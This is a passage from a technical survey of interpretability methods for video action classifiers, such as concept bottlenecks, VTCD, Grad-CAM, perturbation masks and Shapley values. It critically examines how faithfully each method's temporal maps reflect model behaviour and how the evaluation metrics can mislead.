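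Every row peaks at the second window, so the map has a stripe there. Regardless of the number of windows, the rows can peak in at most two columns (unless keys are tied), because each row's maximum falls on either the largest or the smallest key. A clean diagonal is therefore impossible with three or more windows. MoTIF first adds a position signal to each channel, which changes the values but not this limit. A stripe shows that a window had an extreme value in its channel, and it would appear even if the network had not learned to return to that moment.

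The order of the steps also explains their warning that an attention peak alone isn't decisive evidence. The model computes attention before it applies the class weights, so the map for "apple" is the same whether the class is "eat" or "throw". If the class weight for "apple" were zero, the concept would contribute nothing to the class score, even if its map showed a clear stripe. Knab and colleagues therefore read the maps together with the global and local concepts.

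### Whether the name fits the evidence

These outputs are only as informative as the phrases. Because Qwen 3 is given the class label when it proposes concepts, some phrases are close to class names, and an explanation can become circular, showing only when the clip looked like the predicted class. In the apple clip, the most strongly activated concept behind the prediction "eat" was "eat". Knab and colleagues checked how often this happens with one of their smaller encoders, ViT-B/32. On HMDB51, the top global concept closely resembled some class name in 90.3% of explanations and the predicted class in 59.0%. On Breakfast, the figures were 65.5% and 28.2%. Most of MoTIF's advantage doesn't depend on these phrases. After they were removed and the models retrained, MoTIF still beat a time-averaged concept model by 12.8 points on Breakfast, 4.0 on HMDB51 and 3.2 on SSv2, but was 0.6 behind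 on UCF101.

A score can also rise because of something other than the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that concept predictors often use features outside the part of the input where the concept is, such as using a fruit bowl to predict "red fruit". MoTIF's scores seem open to the same problem, because each one compares a phrase with a whole window. Water and a kayak might raise the "paddle" score before a paddle comes into view, and MoTIF has no spatial map that would show this. Scores could also be reversed, because the published training procedure restricts the class weights but not the rescaling factor in step 3. If training made that factor negative, a channel would be most active where its phrase matched worst. Comparing the final activations with the original similarities would show whether this had happened.

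The vocabulary also affects how finely an explanation can divide time. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima, 2026) describes a similar model that feeds concept scores for successive segments into a transformer. Coarse concepts were enough to classify cooking and household videos, but they may not be enough to explain the classification, since a concept as broad as "cooking" would be active throughout a recipe and couldn't show when someone cracked the egg.

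Action concepts help most where appearance is least informative. On SSv2, with one of the stronger encoders, MoTIF reached 33.8% accuracy with object concepts alone, 36.4% with action concepts alone and 37.3% with both. But when the encoder takes only one frame from each window, even the score for "pour" is based on a still image, so the model has to infer movement from how these scores change between windows.

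### The cost of keeping concepts apart

Restricting each concept to its own channel makes MoTIF less accurate. When Knab and colleagues let concepts attend to one another, accuracy on SSv2 rose by up to 10.1 percentage points. That makes sense because the class in SSv2 often depends on the relation between a hand and an object.

The explanations were worse in the version with full attention. For a clip of someone shooting a bow, that version ranked "frown" as the most important concept, with an activation of 4.80, followed by "face" with 1.28. All the others were below 0.01. The network probably didn't rely on a frown, because once channels can exchange information, the one labelled "frown" can carry evidence about the bow, which its label doesn't describe. This is a single example, but the mechanism would apply to any clip.

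Knab and colleagues also tried a compromise, MoTIF-ST, which lets concepts interact within each window before the separate channels attend over time. They call the first stage spatial attention, but it doesn't show where anything is in the frame because it only relates concepts to one another. The model multiplies this stage's output by 0.1 before adding it to the channels. To measure the mixing, they changed one channel slightly and recorded how much the others responded, relative to the changed channel's own response. The average was 0.14% for standard MoTIF and 6.82% for MoTIF-ST.

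The table compares both versions with VideoMAE V2, a strong video transformer without a concept layer, and with a concept model that averages the windows. All three concept models use the same encoder, the largest that Knab and colleagues tried.

| Accuracy (%) | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF101 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged concept model | 75.8 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 |
| MoTIF | 87.5 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 40.4 |
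| MoTIF-ST | 87.3 | 82.1 | 98.4 | 41.9 |
| VideoMAE V2 | – | 88.1 | 99.6 | 76.8 |

Keeping the windows separate instead of averaging them helps most on Breakfast, where it adds 11.7 points, and makes little difference on UCF101. The gain doesn't necessarily come from using the order of the windows. On one Breakfast split, a smaller version of MoTIF beat the averaged model by 6.3 points, and shuffling the windows lowered its score by at most 2.1 points.

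MoTIF scores 36 points below VideoMAE V2 on SSv2, which limits what MoTIF can be used for. Its explanations describe its own predictions, and a model that does so much better on SSv2 must be using information that MoTIF lacks. Explaining VideoMAE therefore requires looking for concepts inside VideoMAE.

### Finding concepts inside a trained transformer

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) presents VTCD, a method that finds concepts without a predefined vocabulary. VTCD takes the internal vectors of one attention head for a set of videos, 30 in the paper's experiments, and divides each video into tubelets, which are connected regions of space and time with similar vectors. It averages the vectors in each tubelet and clusters the averages across videos. Each cluster is a concept, which a person can interpret by looking at the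 regions it covers.

To find out which concepts matter, one could hide each of them and measure the damage. Kowal and colleagues found that this works badly, because transformers usually compensate for a small loss. VTCD instead hides a large random selection of concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeats this thousands of times. The importance of concept $c_i$ is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(D(\tilde y,y)-D(\hat y_k,y)\bigr)\,\mathbb{1}[c_i\in \mathbf C^k]$$

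where *D* measures performance, such as accuracy, $\tilde y$ is the normal prediction, $\hat y_k$ is the prediction with the set $\mathbf C^k$ hidden, and the last factor is 1 if that set includes $c_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each fall in performance counts towards every concept hidden in that round, and the many repetitions separate their effects.

The ranking was tested by removing concepts in order, from most to least important. It did much better than a random order or a ranking made by hiding concepts one at a time, both for VideoMAE and for TCOW, a model that tracks objects while they are out of sight. A ranking based on gradients did about as well for TCOW but much worse for VideoMAE. Removing the one-third of VideoMAE's attention heads that ranked lowest for six SSv2 classes of spills raised accuracy on those classes from 37.1% to 41.4%.

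VTCD can show when a concept appears, because every tubelet has a position in time. For the SSv2 class "dropping something into something", VideoMAE's most important concept covers the object until the hand lets go, then the object and its container. This concept seems to represent the drop, but its single importance score comes from hiding it in all frames, so the score doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the frames before the release, the frames after it or the change between them. A concept that appears throughout a clip can also mislead. The third most important concept marks the same region of every frame, whatever is there, and Kowal and colleagues interpret it as information about position.

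Another approach uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an internal vector as a combination of a few learned features. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard versions find interpretable features in video models, but that these features are too unstable from frame to frame to track, because only a fixed number of the strongest can be active at once. A feature can therefore drop out because others have become stronger, even if its evidence is still on screen. Unstable features can still be important. Removing the ten features with the highest weights from one autoencoder lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, while removing ten random ones did not lower it.

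A feature that seems to represent movement may only represent position. As an object moves left, features that each respond to it at one position activate in sequence, which can look like a response to leftward motion. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) separates the two using videos of a white ball moving on a grey background. The ball's starting point varies so widely, including places off screen, that every visible position is equally likely in every frame. A feature that responds only to position therefore has the same average activation at every time step, whatever the ball's speed or direction. If a feature's average activation does change with speed or direction, the feature must be using more than the current frame.

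Li and colleagues found such features in VideoMAE, TimeSformer and a third video model, but none in an image model used as a control. So video transformers contain temporal features. The test doesn't identify what a feature represents, since a feature that varies with speed may be responding to something else related to speed. VTCD's "dropping" concept hasn't passed such a test, and its behaviour in a few clips would also fit a combination of an object, a container and their positions.

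### Testing a concept chosen in advance

Video-TCAV, by Saha and colleagues, tests a concept that a person chooses. It extends TCAV, a method for still images described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). TCAV runs examples of the concept and a set of random examples through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. If moving an example's activations slightly in that direction raises the class score, the class is sensitive to the concept for that example. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's examples for which this is true.

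Saha and colleagues applied this to a video transformer and the class "playing tennis". They used an object detector to cut out people, rackets and balls, then made concept clips that either repeated a still crop or followed the object as it moved. They tested 30 tennis videos, with 25 to 30 clips per concept. The still concepts were hard to distinguish from a random concept, especially in early layers, while the moving ones stood out clearly in later layers. When they compared still and moving versions of the same concept, the final layer favoured only the moving version.

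This suggests that the model uses motion to recognise tennis. However, a clip made from one repeated frame is an unusual input for a video model, so the boundary between still and moving rackets may mainly separate frozen clips from normal ones. Clips of rackets moving in ways that don't occur in tennis would be a better control. The score also counts a tiny positive sensitivity the same as a large one, and *α-TCAV* (2026) shows that this all-or-nothing count can have a large variance. With 30 videos, a single change of sign moves the score by more than three points.

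Unlike an image concept, a Video-TCAV concept can include movement. But the score is a fraction of videos, so it gives no value for individual frames. It can support the claim that racket movement matters to the class "playing tennis" in general, but it can't show which stroke mattered in a particular clip.

### Separating motion from objects and scenes

A phrase such as "arm swing" describes movement poorly, and a heat-map, as in the "put-down plate" example, doesn't separate movement from appearance. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced DANCE, which addresses both problems by using separate concepts for motion, objects and scenes. The object and scene concepts are phrases, while the motion concepts are short sequences of human poses, which a user sees as a moving stick figure.

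To find them, DANCE selects short clips around key frames in the training videos, estimates the positions of the body's joints in each frame and clusters the resulting sequences. It then trains a layer that uses a summary of the whole video to predict which concepts are present, and a linear classifier that predicts the action from those concepts. As in MoTIF, a concept's contribution is its activation multiplied by its class weight.

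DANCE loses little accuracy by using a concept layer. Compared with the same encoder without one, it lost 0.9 points on UCF101 and 2.8 on HAA-100, a set of human actions, and gained slightly on two other datasets. With its stronger encoders, MoTIF has higher published accuracy than DANCE on UCF101 and HAA-100, but with ViT-B/32 it reached only 61.3% on HAA-100, against DANCE's 70.7%. The comparison therefore reflects differences in encoders more than differences in how the methods handle time.

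In a user study, participants preferred DANCE's explanations to VTCD's in over 70% of responses, which is evidence that DANCE's explanations are plausible. When Lee and colleagues played a video of a full-body bow backwards, the prediction changed to "burpee" and the main motion concepts changed to ones that resemble standing up. This single clip shows that the explanation can respond to the direction of a movement.

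Yet DANCE can't show when the movement happened. The poses in a sequence are ordered, but each concept has only one activation for the whole video. Each training pose can be traced to its key clip, but this timing is lost when DANCE labels a video as containing a concept if any of its key clips does. If a person bends down twice, the explanation contains one "lowering" concept and doesn't distinguish the two occasions.

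Pose sequences also leave out everything that isn't a body. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with DANCE, points out that they can't represent a ball's flight or an interaction between two players. TraCE follows individual pixels from frame to frame and clusters their paths, so a motion concept can come from a person, an object or both. It labels each training video with the share of its paths that belong to each concept. These labels record how common a movement was in the video but, again, not when it occurred.

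## Maps from gradients and from removing frames, and how maps are tested

Gradient and removal methods work on an ordinary trained classifier and give each frame a weight, whereas concept models such as DANCE and TraCE explain only classifiers built around concepts.

### Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

Grad-CAM starts from a layer of a convolutional network, usually the last one. The layer's output has many channels, each a grid of activations that are high where some learned pattern occurs. In a video network, the grid has a time axis as well as two spatial ones. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a class score over the grid, which gives one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted channels:

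$$a_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t,i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{t,i,j}}\qquad\qquad L_{t,i,j}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k a_k\,A^k_{t,i,j}\Bigr)$$

Here $y_c$ is the score for class *c*, $A^k$ is channel *k*, *Z* is the number of cells in the grid, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Extending Grad-CAM from images to video only adds the time index *t* to the sums, but it causes two problems. Each channel gets a single weight for the whole clip, so a pattern that supports the class early on and counts against it later is weighted by the average of the two effects. The map can also be very coarse in time. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that many video networks pool over time, so adjacent frames receive the same map. The usual version of r3d-18, a small 3D convolutional network, reduces 16 frames to 2 time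 steps by its last layer, so Grad-CAM at that layer can do little more than compare the first half of the clip with the second.

Integrated gradients keeps the full resolution of the input. It starts from a reference clip $x'$, often an entirely black one, moves in small steps to the real clip $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+s(x-x')\bigr)\,ds$$

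The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the two clips' scores, and summing them within a frame gives that frame's weight. The result depends on the reference. With a black reference, a black object gets no weight, because its pixels don't change along the path.

### Learning which parts to keep

Removal methods edit the clip and record what happens to the prediction. Trying every combination is impractical, since even 8 whole frames have 256 subsets. Extremal Perturbation, a method first designed for images, uses gradient descent to learn a mask instead. In the video version by Li and colleagues, the mask *M* has a value between 0 (blurred) and 1 (sharp) for every pixel in every frame, and a budget *v* sets the share of pixels that should stay sharp. The method looks for

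$$M_v=\arg\min_M\;\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M)-r_v\rVert^2-\Phi_c(M\otimes X)$$

where $\Phi_c(M\otimes X)$ is the probability of class *c* for the partly blurred clip, sort(*M*) lists the mask's values from largest to smallest, and $r_v$ is a list of ones up to the budget, followed by zeros. The first term fills the budget, and the second keeps the probability high. A further step looks for the smallest budget that still reaches a chosen probability.

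This search resembles the search for adversarial inputs, patterns that mean nothing to a person but that a network classifies with confidence. A mask of scattered specks might succeed by creating such a pattern rather than by preserving evidence. Li and colleagues therefore added a term that favours compact blobs extending over several frames, and called the result STEP, for Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation. They chose not to penalise differences between neighbouring frames, because that tends to make the mask the same in every frame.

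Both methods return a single mask over space and time, so neither can separate appearance from movement in the "put-down plate" example.

### Separate masks for where and when

The factored method of Vasu and colleagues learns two masks for the same trained classifier. The appearance mask $M_a$ has a value for every pixel in every frame, and the motion mask $M_m$ has one value per frame. In the two kitchen datasets, the classifier has separate outputs for the noun and the verb, so the appearance mask can highlight the pixels that support "plate" and the motion mask can highlight the frames that support "put down".

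The method repeats three steps 500 times for each clip, which takes about 12 seconds:

1. It blurs the clip heavily wherever the appearance mask is low.
2. It drops every frame whose motion value is 0.5 or less and puts a copy of the nearest kept frame in its place. The copy comes from the blurred clip, not the original.
3. It runs the classifier and adjusts both masks to reduce the loss.

Choosing a frame is all-or-nothing, so it has no useful gradient. The method uses this all-or-nothing choice when it runs the classifier, but takes the gradient from a smooth version in which every frame contributes according to its distance and motion value.

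The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log p_{\text{noun}}-\log p_{\text{verb}}+\lambda_A\mathcal L^a_{\text{area}}+\lambda_M\mathcal L^m_{\text{area}}+\lambda_S\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}+\lambda_D\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}$$

The first two terms keep the prediction intact, and the smoothness term comes from STEP. Unlike STEP's, the area terms penalise only what exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget allows two frames out of four but one is enough, so the best mask is (1, 0, 0, 0). STEP's squared penalty measures the difference from (1, 1, 0, 0), so it is 1 because of the unused frame, while the one-sided penalty is 0. With the TSM classifier on EGTEA Gaze+, the appearance mask settled at 12% of the pixels, although its budget was 53%.

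The separation loss links the two masks:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-M_{m,t})\,\bar a_t$$

where *T* is the number of frames and $\bar a_t$ is the average of the appearance mask over frame *t*. When the motion mask drops a frame, the frame's own pixels never reach the classifier, so any highlight on them would mean nothing. The loss charges for such highlights in full when $M_{m,t}$ is 0 and not at all when it is 1, which pushes the appearance mask onto the kept frames.

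For one EGTEA clip that TSM classified as "pour water", the motion mask kept two of the eight frames, both showing a hand working the tap above a pot. The appearance mask covered the tap, the pot and the hand. For some verbs, such as "wash", the motion mask often kept almost no frames.

The appearance and motion masks are less distinct than their names suggest. When Vasu and colleagues measured the gradients at the end of the search, the verb loss had nearly as large a gradient on the appearance mask as the noun loss, with a median verb-to-noun ratio of 0.85. On the motion mask, the noun loss had the larger gradient, with a noun-to-verb ratio of 1.23. SSv2 has no separate nouns and verbs, so for that dataset they added a term that draws the motion mask towards frames with visible movement. This builds in the assumption that the motion evidence lies in those frames, though the final masks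 correlated only moderately with the amount of movement, at 0.37.

### What to put in place of a dropped frame

Most video classifiers need a fixed number of frames, so removing a frame means replacing it. Suppose a four-frame clip shows a hand moving steadily from left to right through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we remove the two middle frames. Black frames would make the clip flash, which is unlike anything in the training data. Shuffling would give an order such as 1, 3, 2, 4, adding a backward jerk that wasn't in the original clip. Blending frames 1 and 4 would show two faint hands. Copying the nearest kept frame would give 1, 1, 4, 4, using only real frames.

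Vasu and colleagues' claim that copying reduces the movement to exactly zero holds only within each run of copies. The hand still jumps where the two runs meet, and a classifier may recognise the action from that jump.

Wijayasingha measured how much different replacements disturb a model's predictions, using a standard distance between the original and new probabilities. The values here are multiplied by 10,000:

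| Replacement | UCF101, mc3-18 | SSv2, V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous kept frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Next kept frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Interpolated pixels | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Average frame | 10.9 | 187.4 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |

Copying disturbs the predictions least on both datasets. This may be because the new clip looks natural or because the replacement removed little. For example, if frames 3 and 4 both show the plate touching the table, replacing frame 3 with frame 4 leaves the evidence in place.

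### The tests on a four-frame clip

The standard tests rank frames by their weights in a map, then track the class probability as frames are added or removed in that order. In an invented clip, a hand holds a plate (frame 1), lowers it (2), sets it on the table (3) and withdraws (4). The classifier predicts "put down plate" with probability 0.90, and a map gives the frames weights of 0.12, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.08, so the order is 2, 3, 1, 4.

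Insertion starts from a blank clip and adds frames in that order. Deletion starts from the full clip and removes them in the same order. Suppose the probabilities are:

| Frames added or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the average height of the line through the five points. For insertion, it is 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.45), where the first and last terms are half the values at the end points. A good map has a high insertion AUC, because adding the top-ranked frames restores most of the probability, and a low deletion AUC, because deleting them removes most of it. Reversing the map's ranking of the frames would swap the two areas.

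F+ and F− require a yes-or-no mask instead of an order. If the mask keeps frames 2 and 3, the classifier receives 2, 2, 3, 3 and gives "put down plate" a probability of 0.80. The prediction stays the same, so the clip counts towards F+. With frames 2 and 3 removed, the classifier receives 1, 1, 4, 4 and the probability falls to 0.20. The clip also counts towards F− because the classifier now predicts a different class.

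A mask that kept only frame 2 could pass the first test and fail the second. The probability would be 0.50 with frame 2 alone, which may still be the highest, but it would be 0.60 without frame 2, so the prediction would not change. F+ and F− are the shares of clips that pass the first and second tests. A mask that keeps everything always passes the first test, so F+ means little without the size of the mask.

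### How the factored masks scored

Vasu and colleagues tested the two masks separately. The table gives their results for the motion mask with TSM. Extremal Perturbation and STEP have no motion mask, so the researchers added one to each.

| Dataset and method | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | F+ | F− | Frames kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens: Extremal Perturbation | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 62% |
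| EPIC-Kitchens: STEP | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 90% |
| EPIC-Kitchens: factored | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 25% |
| EGTEA: Extremal Perturbation | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 62% |
| EGTEA: STEP | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 82% |
| EGTEA: factored | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 38% |
| SSv2: Extremal Perturbation | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 64% |
| SSv2: STEP | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 87% |
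| SSv2: factored | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 22% |

On the kitchen datasets, the factored masks keep far fewer frames, and those frames almost always preserve the prediction. Removing them usually changes the prediction on EGTEA and changes it in 62% of cases on EPIC-Kitchens.

The large gaps in deletion AUC and F− may be partly due to how the test works, though. Vasu and colleagues start the motion test from the clip blurred by the appearance mask. The separation loss removes the appearance mask from the frames that the motion mask drops, so those frames are blurred almost all over. Once the test deletes the kept frames, the classifier has only copies of blurred frames left, and its confidence would probably fall sharply even if the motion mask had chosen its frames badly. STEP and Extremal Perturbation have no separation loss, so their remaining frames still contain sharp regions.

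A trial on EGTEA fits this suspicion, because motion deletion AUC fell from 0.48 to 0.08 when Vasu and colleagues added the separation loss to a simpler version of the method. Deleting each method's chosen frames from the same unblurred clip would show how much of the advantage comes from choosing better frames.

The method is weakest on SSv2. Keeping only the frames it selected preserved the prediction in just 13% of clips, compared with 93% for STEP, which keeps nearly four times as many frames. The method keeps 22% of eight frames, so the classifier receives fewer than two distinct images on average, which is often too few to show that someone pushed something from left to right. When TimeSformer replaced TSM, F+ on SSv2 rose to 0.41, but F− was 0.42, below both rivals.

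### Why insertion favours larger masks

The factored masks usually score lower than the largest masks on insertion AUC, and Vasu and colleagues argue that this measure rewards size. Their masks contain mostly zeros and ones, so a mask ranks its highlighted pixels ahead of the others but barely ranks the rest. The test reveals the highlighted pixels first and the rest in an arbitrary order, so a larger mask determines which pixels appear for more of the test.

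They prove a version of this for two masks that cover fractions $a_1<a_2$ of the clip and rank the shared area identically. Under idealised conditions, if the probability keeps rising by at least σ per unit of area while the larger mask reveals its extra part, then the larger mask's insertion AUC is higher by at least

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\,(a_2-a_1)^2$$

With σ = 0.5 and masks of 10% and 60%, that is 0.06. In deletion, by contrast, removing more pixels adds almost nothing to the area once the evidence is gone and the probability is at its minimum.

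They also built artificial masks in which 90% of the highlighted positions came from the top of a gradient ranking. When the masks grew from 5% to 60% of the clip, insertion AUC rose from 0.31 to 0.51, while deletion AUC fell only from 0.24 to 0.22.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the larger mask's higher score is unjustified. The proof only works if the extra area raises the probability, which would mean the smaller mask left out something useful. The artificial masks have the same problem, because a larger mask with the same proportion of good positions contains more of them.

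Vasu and colleagues conclude that deletion AUC, on which their method leads, should be the main measure, but their appendix gives a good reason not to rely on it alone. When they gave the separation loss very little weight on SSv2, motion deletion AUC dropped to 0.026, far better than any score in the table. But the mask had collapsed, with an insertion AUC of 0.042 and an F+ of 0.04. They acknowledge that a low deletion score is not evidence of a good explanation.

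Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, distrust deletion for another reason. They found that insertion and deletion could rank attribution methods differently, and they blame deletion, which they think tends to create adversarial inputs as it gradually empties the clip. Because research groups disagree about deletion, a good score on only one of the two measures is weak evidence for a map.

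### Do gradient maps beat a random order?

Wijayasingha compared several ways of ranking frames by insertion AUC, using copied frames as the filling:

| Ranking | mc3-18, UCF101 | r3d-18, UCF101 | V-JEPA 2, SSv2 | TimeSformer, SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| STAA (attention) | – | – | 0.47 | 0.38 |
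| Backward selection | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Backward selection, Wijayasingha's own method, repeatedly drops the frame whose removal lowers the probability least, and ranks the frames by how long they remain. It should win, since it directly targets what insertion AUC measures. More surprisingly, Grad-CAM beats a random order for only one of the four models, and STAA's frame scores do worse than random for both transformers.

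This result is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because a random order tends to pick frames from all over the clip. After three or four of them, the classifier has a rough version of the whole action. If a map correctly marks four neighbouring frames, revealing them means showing the classifier nearly the same image four times. Grad-CAM's one success may also be due to the model's architecture, since mc3-18 in its usual form keeps all 16 time steps to the last layer, while r3d-18 keeps 2.

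In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) found that gradient methods did better than chance. They used VideoMamba, a model that reads tokens in sequence and accumulates information in a running state. They replaced hidden pixels with the dataset's average and scored each method by insertion AUC minus deletion AUC. For whole frames of COIN videos, the score was −0.02 for a random order, 0.06 for Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), 0.14 for integrated gradients and 0.30 for READ, which traces the contributions to the running state back to individual tokens. The models, datasets and fillings all differ from Wijayasingha's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a method's score in one setting is poor evidence of how it will score in another.

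### When several frames show the same evidence

Removal tests work poorly when frames are redundant. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when the corresponding frame is present and 0 when it is blank. The class score could be $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ if either frame is enough for the prediction, or $x_1x_2$ if both are needed.

| | Either frame is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when one frame goes | 0 | 1 |
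| Score when only one frame stays | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for each frame, full clip | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each frame | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of each frame | ½ | ½ |

When either of two frames is enough to support a prediction, removing one changes nothing. A map made by removing single frames therefore gives zero to both, even though the prediction depends entirely on the pair. The ordinary gradient has the same defect.

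The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging each frame's contribution over every order in which the frames could be added. If either of two frames is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each receives one half on average. If both frames are necessary, whichever is added second gets all the credit, and each again averages one half. The Shapley map is therefore the same whether either frame is enough or both are needed. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the score with one frame removed and also with one frame kept alone.

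Near-duplicate frames distort Shapley values in another way. Suppose a prediction requires a release, visible in one frame, and a fall, visible in any of four nearly identical frames. The release frame gets credit whenever at least one fall frame is added before it, which happens in 4 out of 5 orders, so its value is 0.8. Each fall frame gets 0.05. If the fall had occupied a single frame, the release and the fall would each have had a value of 0.5.

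Grouping similar frames first reduces the problem. *MoCKEFA* (2026) computes Shapley values for a few keyframes instead of every frame, and fills the gaps with neutral frames. Averaging over orders seems to help in practice. For models that mark where an action starts and ends, *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) reports that this averaging was more faithful than integrated gradients on every measure of class attribution. One of those measures removes whole blocks of neighbouring time steps, because they can carry evidence that matters only in combination.

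Real videos contain a lot of redundancy. After finding one set of frames that keeps the probability within 10% of its original value, Wijayasingha masks that set and searches the remaining frames for another. On SSv2, V-JEPA 2 had an average of 3.6 separate sets per clip, and TimeSformer had 1.9. Removing the best set from a typical V-JEPA 2 clip would leave two or three others, so a removal test could make a correct map look wrong.

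### A highlighted region that the model could do without

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) examines the internals of a video transformer trained on Kinetics-400. It uses two bowling clips, one of a strike and one of a gutter ball. A map of how much each token contributed to the class "bowling" mostly marked the rolling ball and the moment it hit the pins.

Chereddy then set the top 10% of tokens (313) to zero. For the strike clip, the "bowling" score fell from 17.00 to 16.66, still well above the runner-up, "throwing ball", at about 9. For the gutter clip, the "bowling" score fell from 16.52 to 16.50.

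The result shows that the model did not need the marked tokens to recognise bowling in these clips, but it does not show that the map is false. The lane and the rest of the scene may be enough for "bowling", which would make the impact one of several sufficient pieces of evidence. Zeroing a random 10% of the tokens would have been a useful comparison. Without it, we cannot tell whether even the fall of 0.34 is larger than zeroing any 10% would cause.

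The same study found that the model distinguishes the strike from the gutter ball internally, although both get the same label. Chereddy copied the output of single blocks from the strike run into the gutter run and measured how much of the difference in the final layer reappeared. Attention blocks recovered 38% to 54%, and MLP blocks 42% to 60%. The recovery figure is based on the sizes of two changes, with only a rough check that they point the same way, so some of the recovered difference may be unrelated to the outcome of the throw. Chereddy also acknowledges that the result comes from one pair of clips.

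### Checking a map against an untrained network

Another test, the randomisation check, changes the model instead of the clip. It replaces the trained weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time from the output backwards, and computes the map again. If the new map looks like the old one, the map can't have depended on what the network learned about actions.

Some maps could fail for understandable reasons. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its reference, so the outline of a bright object can appear in the map even when the gradients are noise. In video, a map may also change in space but not in time. If the network's design gives the first frame extra influence, the map could peak at that frame however the weights are changed, so it makes sense to compare the temporal profiles separately.

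Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence for a method. One that drew a fresh random map each time would also pass, because its maps for the trained and randomised networks would never match. A sound method can fail the check if the model really does use every frame equally, since its temporal profile should then be uniform and the randomised network's may be too. Trędowicz and colleagues report that sanity checks support READ's maps, but they compare READ with other methods using insertion, deletion and labelled times.

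### Are edited clips a fair test?

One objection applies to all the removal tests: an edited clip is unlike anything in the model's training data. If greying out three frames lowers the probability, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar grey frames.

One reply is to choose better replacements, usually by copying a neighbour. *What Places an Action Boundary?* instead takes the missing steps from other videos that don't contain the action, and averages over three of them. This removes the evidence more thoroughly than copying does, but it splices two scenes together. Generative models could produce smoother replacements, but Wijayasingha avoids them because they might reconstruct what the test removed.

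Another option is to use a model that can handle shorter clips. Play Fair, an earlier method, did this by building a classifier that accepts different numbers of frames. *MoCKEFA* points out that the resulting attributions describe that classifier, not the original one. Retraining a model on masked clips would raise the same problem.

A third reply is to grant that the filling is strange and control for it. If removing the three highest-ranked frames hurts much more than removing three random ones with the same filling, the strangeness of the filling can't easily account for the difference. The random rows in the comparisons are therefore very important. The control is weakest for learned masks, because STEP and similar methods search through hundreds of edited clips for one that gets a high probability, and may settle on an edit that happens to exploit the model. A random mask of the same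 size isn't the result of such a search. Learning the mask with one kind of replacement and testing it with another would be more convincing, since a mask that exploits a quirk of blurring should lose its advantage when the hidden parts come from another video.

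## Why a map comes out uniform

A temporal profile can be nearly flat because the evidence was present throughout the clip, but also because the model doesn't use timing, the scores behind the weights are too small to form a peak, or the method averages a peak away. In the last two cases, the prediction may still depend on a single moment that the map doesn't show.

### Evidence that lasts

Knab and colleagues interpret a nearly uniform map to mean that a concept is present throughout the clip. The map for "paddle" in a kayaking clip that MoTIF classified correctly fits this interpretation, because the paddle stays in view. They interpret the flat maps for "scoreboard" and "grill" in two misclassified clips the same way.

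A constant score produces a uniform map whatever its value, so a uniform map can't distinguish a paddle that is always there from one that never appears. The main support for the reading of the kayaking clip comes from the concept scores, which rank "paddle" among the most important concepts and change little from window to window.

MoTIF adds a position signal to each channel, which can make a concept's map slightly uneven even when the concept is perfectly constant. The slight emphasis on two windows in the "paddle" map may therefore reflect that signal rather than the paddle.

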